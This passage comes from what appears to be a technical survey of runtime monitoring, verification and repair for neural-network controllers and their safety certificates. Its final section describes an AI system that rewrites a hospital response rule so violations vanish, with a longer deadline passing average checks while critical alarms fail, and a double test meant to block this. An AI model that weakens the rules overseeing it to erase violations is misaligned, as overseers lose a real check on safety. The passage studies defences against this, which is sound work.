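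Continuous updates also make an alarm harder to interpret. It indicates that the condition probably failed at some point since the evidence last equaled 1, perhaps under weights that the policy no longer uses. Resetting the evidence at each update would avoid this, but every reset allows another 5% chance of a false alarm. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the 5% among episodes, for example by halving the share each time. The threshold in the tenth episode would then be 20,480 instead of 20. Giacobbe and colleagues' monitor keeps part of its initial euro in reserve for new bets, so an engineer could start a new bet after each update without increasing the total false-alarm probability.

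Unlike a conformal margin, this alarm needs no new calibration runs after an update. But it limits only false alarms. If a new policy breaks the certificate, there is no general limit on how long detection will take.

### Checking the certificate just ahead of the plant

If engineers have a model of the plant, they can check part of the certificate exactly instead of waiting for evidence. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that does this for the states the plant could reach in the next few seconds. The monitor treats the policy as a black box but needs to know the limits on its commands. It uses these limits and the model to calculate a region that contains all those states. If the region includes no unsafe state, the plant is safe for that period whatever the policy does. Otherwise, the monitor checks the barrier's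 conditions along the part of its boundary inside the region. The barrier is a piecewise-linear network, so checking each piece takes only a small calculation.

They tested this on a simulated satellite approaching another, with a new command every 0.1 seconds. A check of one eight-layer barrier over all states, run in advance, had not finished after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when looking 20 seconds ahead. Looking further ahead also exposed more errors. For a larger barrier known to be wrong, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when looking 20 seconds ahead.

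The proof that warnings come in time requires every check to finish before the next reading, so a low average check time is not enough. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks can take longer near the barrier's boundary, where a late warning would do the most harm.

When the policy's weights change, the region of possible futures stays valid as long as the command limits do, but the barrier check may not. Its published conditions include the command that the policy would give in each state, which a monitor can't calculate without access to the policy. To be valid for any policy, the check would have to cover every permitted command, because a new policy might choose an unsafe command even when a safe one is available.

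### Repairing the policy and the certificate

An alarm also provides data for retraining. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) run a policy in a system without random disturbances and record the states where it breaks a safety rule or a condition of its certificate. They add these states to the training data, retrain both networks and repeat until the monitor finds no more violations. They state that this can't guarantee correctness when the dynamics are unknown. Later runs may still reach states that the monitor never checked.

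*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof, but for a narrower problem, in which a new, permanent obstacle appears and the plant's dynamics are known. The method draws a box around the obstacle and keeps the old policy and barrier everywhere else. Inside the box, it first adjusts only the last layer of the barrier. If that fails, it also adjusts the policy, and as a last resort it retrains both there. A final check covers the steps on which the plant enters or leaves the box.

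In four simulated systems, the repair worked for all five obstacles. It took between 11 seconds and about 15 minutes in the cases listed in the main results, and was 17.3 times as fast as full retraining in the cases where retraining succeeded. After five repairs, the policies earned 16.2% less reward than the originals. With three obstacles in one system, the repairs and their checks took 96 seconds, while a shield took 573 seconds over 200 runs because it had to intervene again on every encounter.

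Until a repair finishes, the plant has no valid certificate near the obstacle, so it would have to wait or use a backup controller. A statistical alarm alone could not start this repair, because Lv and colleagues' method requires knowing where the obstacle is and how the plant moves. An alarm often means that the model of the plant is wrong, but it does not show what is wrong with it.

### When AI proposes a new rule

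All these methods keep the safety requirement fixed. Lanotte considers what happens when an AI system proposes changes to the temporal rule itself. One example is a hospital rule that a nurse must respond to a low-oxygen alarm within a certain time in at least 90% of cases. If staffing changes, the rule may fail constantly, and the violations don't show whether the rule is out of date or care has become worse. An AI system that could rewrite the rule freely might end the violations by making the rule meaningless.

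Lanotte's first protection is a core that no revision can change. The designer specifies which alarms the rule must always cover, what the response must always include, and the range of permitted deadlines and success rates. This is not enough. In a simulated case, the AI system proposed extending the deadline from 3 time units to 8, which the core allowed. Nurses then met the deadline for 95.3% of all alarms but only 60.8% of the critical ones. Critical alarms were a tenth of the total, so their failures hardly affected the average. The AI system was not hiding this, since it had been given only average success rates.

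Lanotte therefore tests each proposal on all alarms and again on the critical ones alone, using only alarms that occur after the AI system has made its choice. For each group, the test calculates a lower limit on the success rate that remains valid however often it is checked. The new rule takes effect only when both limits are high enough. In the hospital example, a test of the average alone accepted the longer deadline after 3,321 alarms, while the double test never accepted it. In 27 of 100 longer simulations with repeated proposals, the average test accepted at least one rule while critical cases were below their required rate. The double test did this in none of the simulations.

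With a required rate of 90% and a typical error limit, the double test needs 928 critical cases without a single failure. If only one alarm in a hundred is critical, that takes about 92,800 alarms. The test can also take a long time to accept a valid proposal. When the true rate for critical cases was 92%, it accepted none of 100 valid proposals within the simulated period. Each version of the rule allows only one proposal, so a proposal that never passes blocks all later ones.

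A new rule never applies to cases that are already open. If a satellite must reset its power bus within three steps of a voltage dip, and a revision extends the limit to eight, a dip just before the revision still has the three-step limit. Otherwise, a revision could retroactively turn a violation into a success.

The test certifies that the average success probability during the trial was high enough in both groups. The chance that this is wrong for any revision ever accepted stays below a limit chosen at the start. The guarantee holds even if conditions change during the trial, so a policy may learn while it runs. However, it doesn't cover anything after the new rule takes effect. If operators upload new weights the next day, the longer deadline remains in force even though the trial measured only the old policy.
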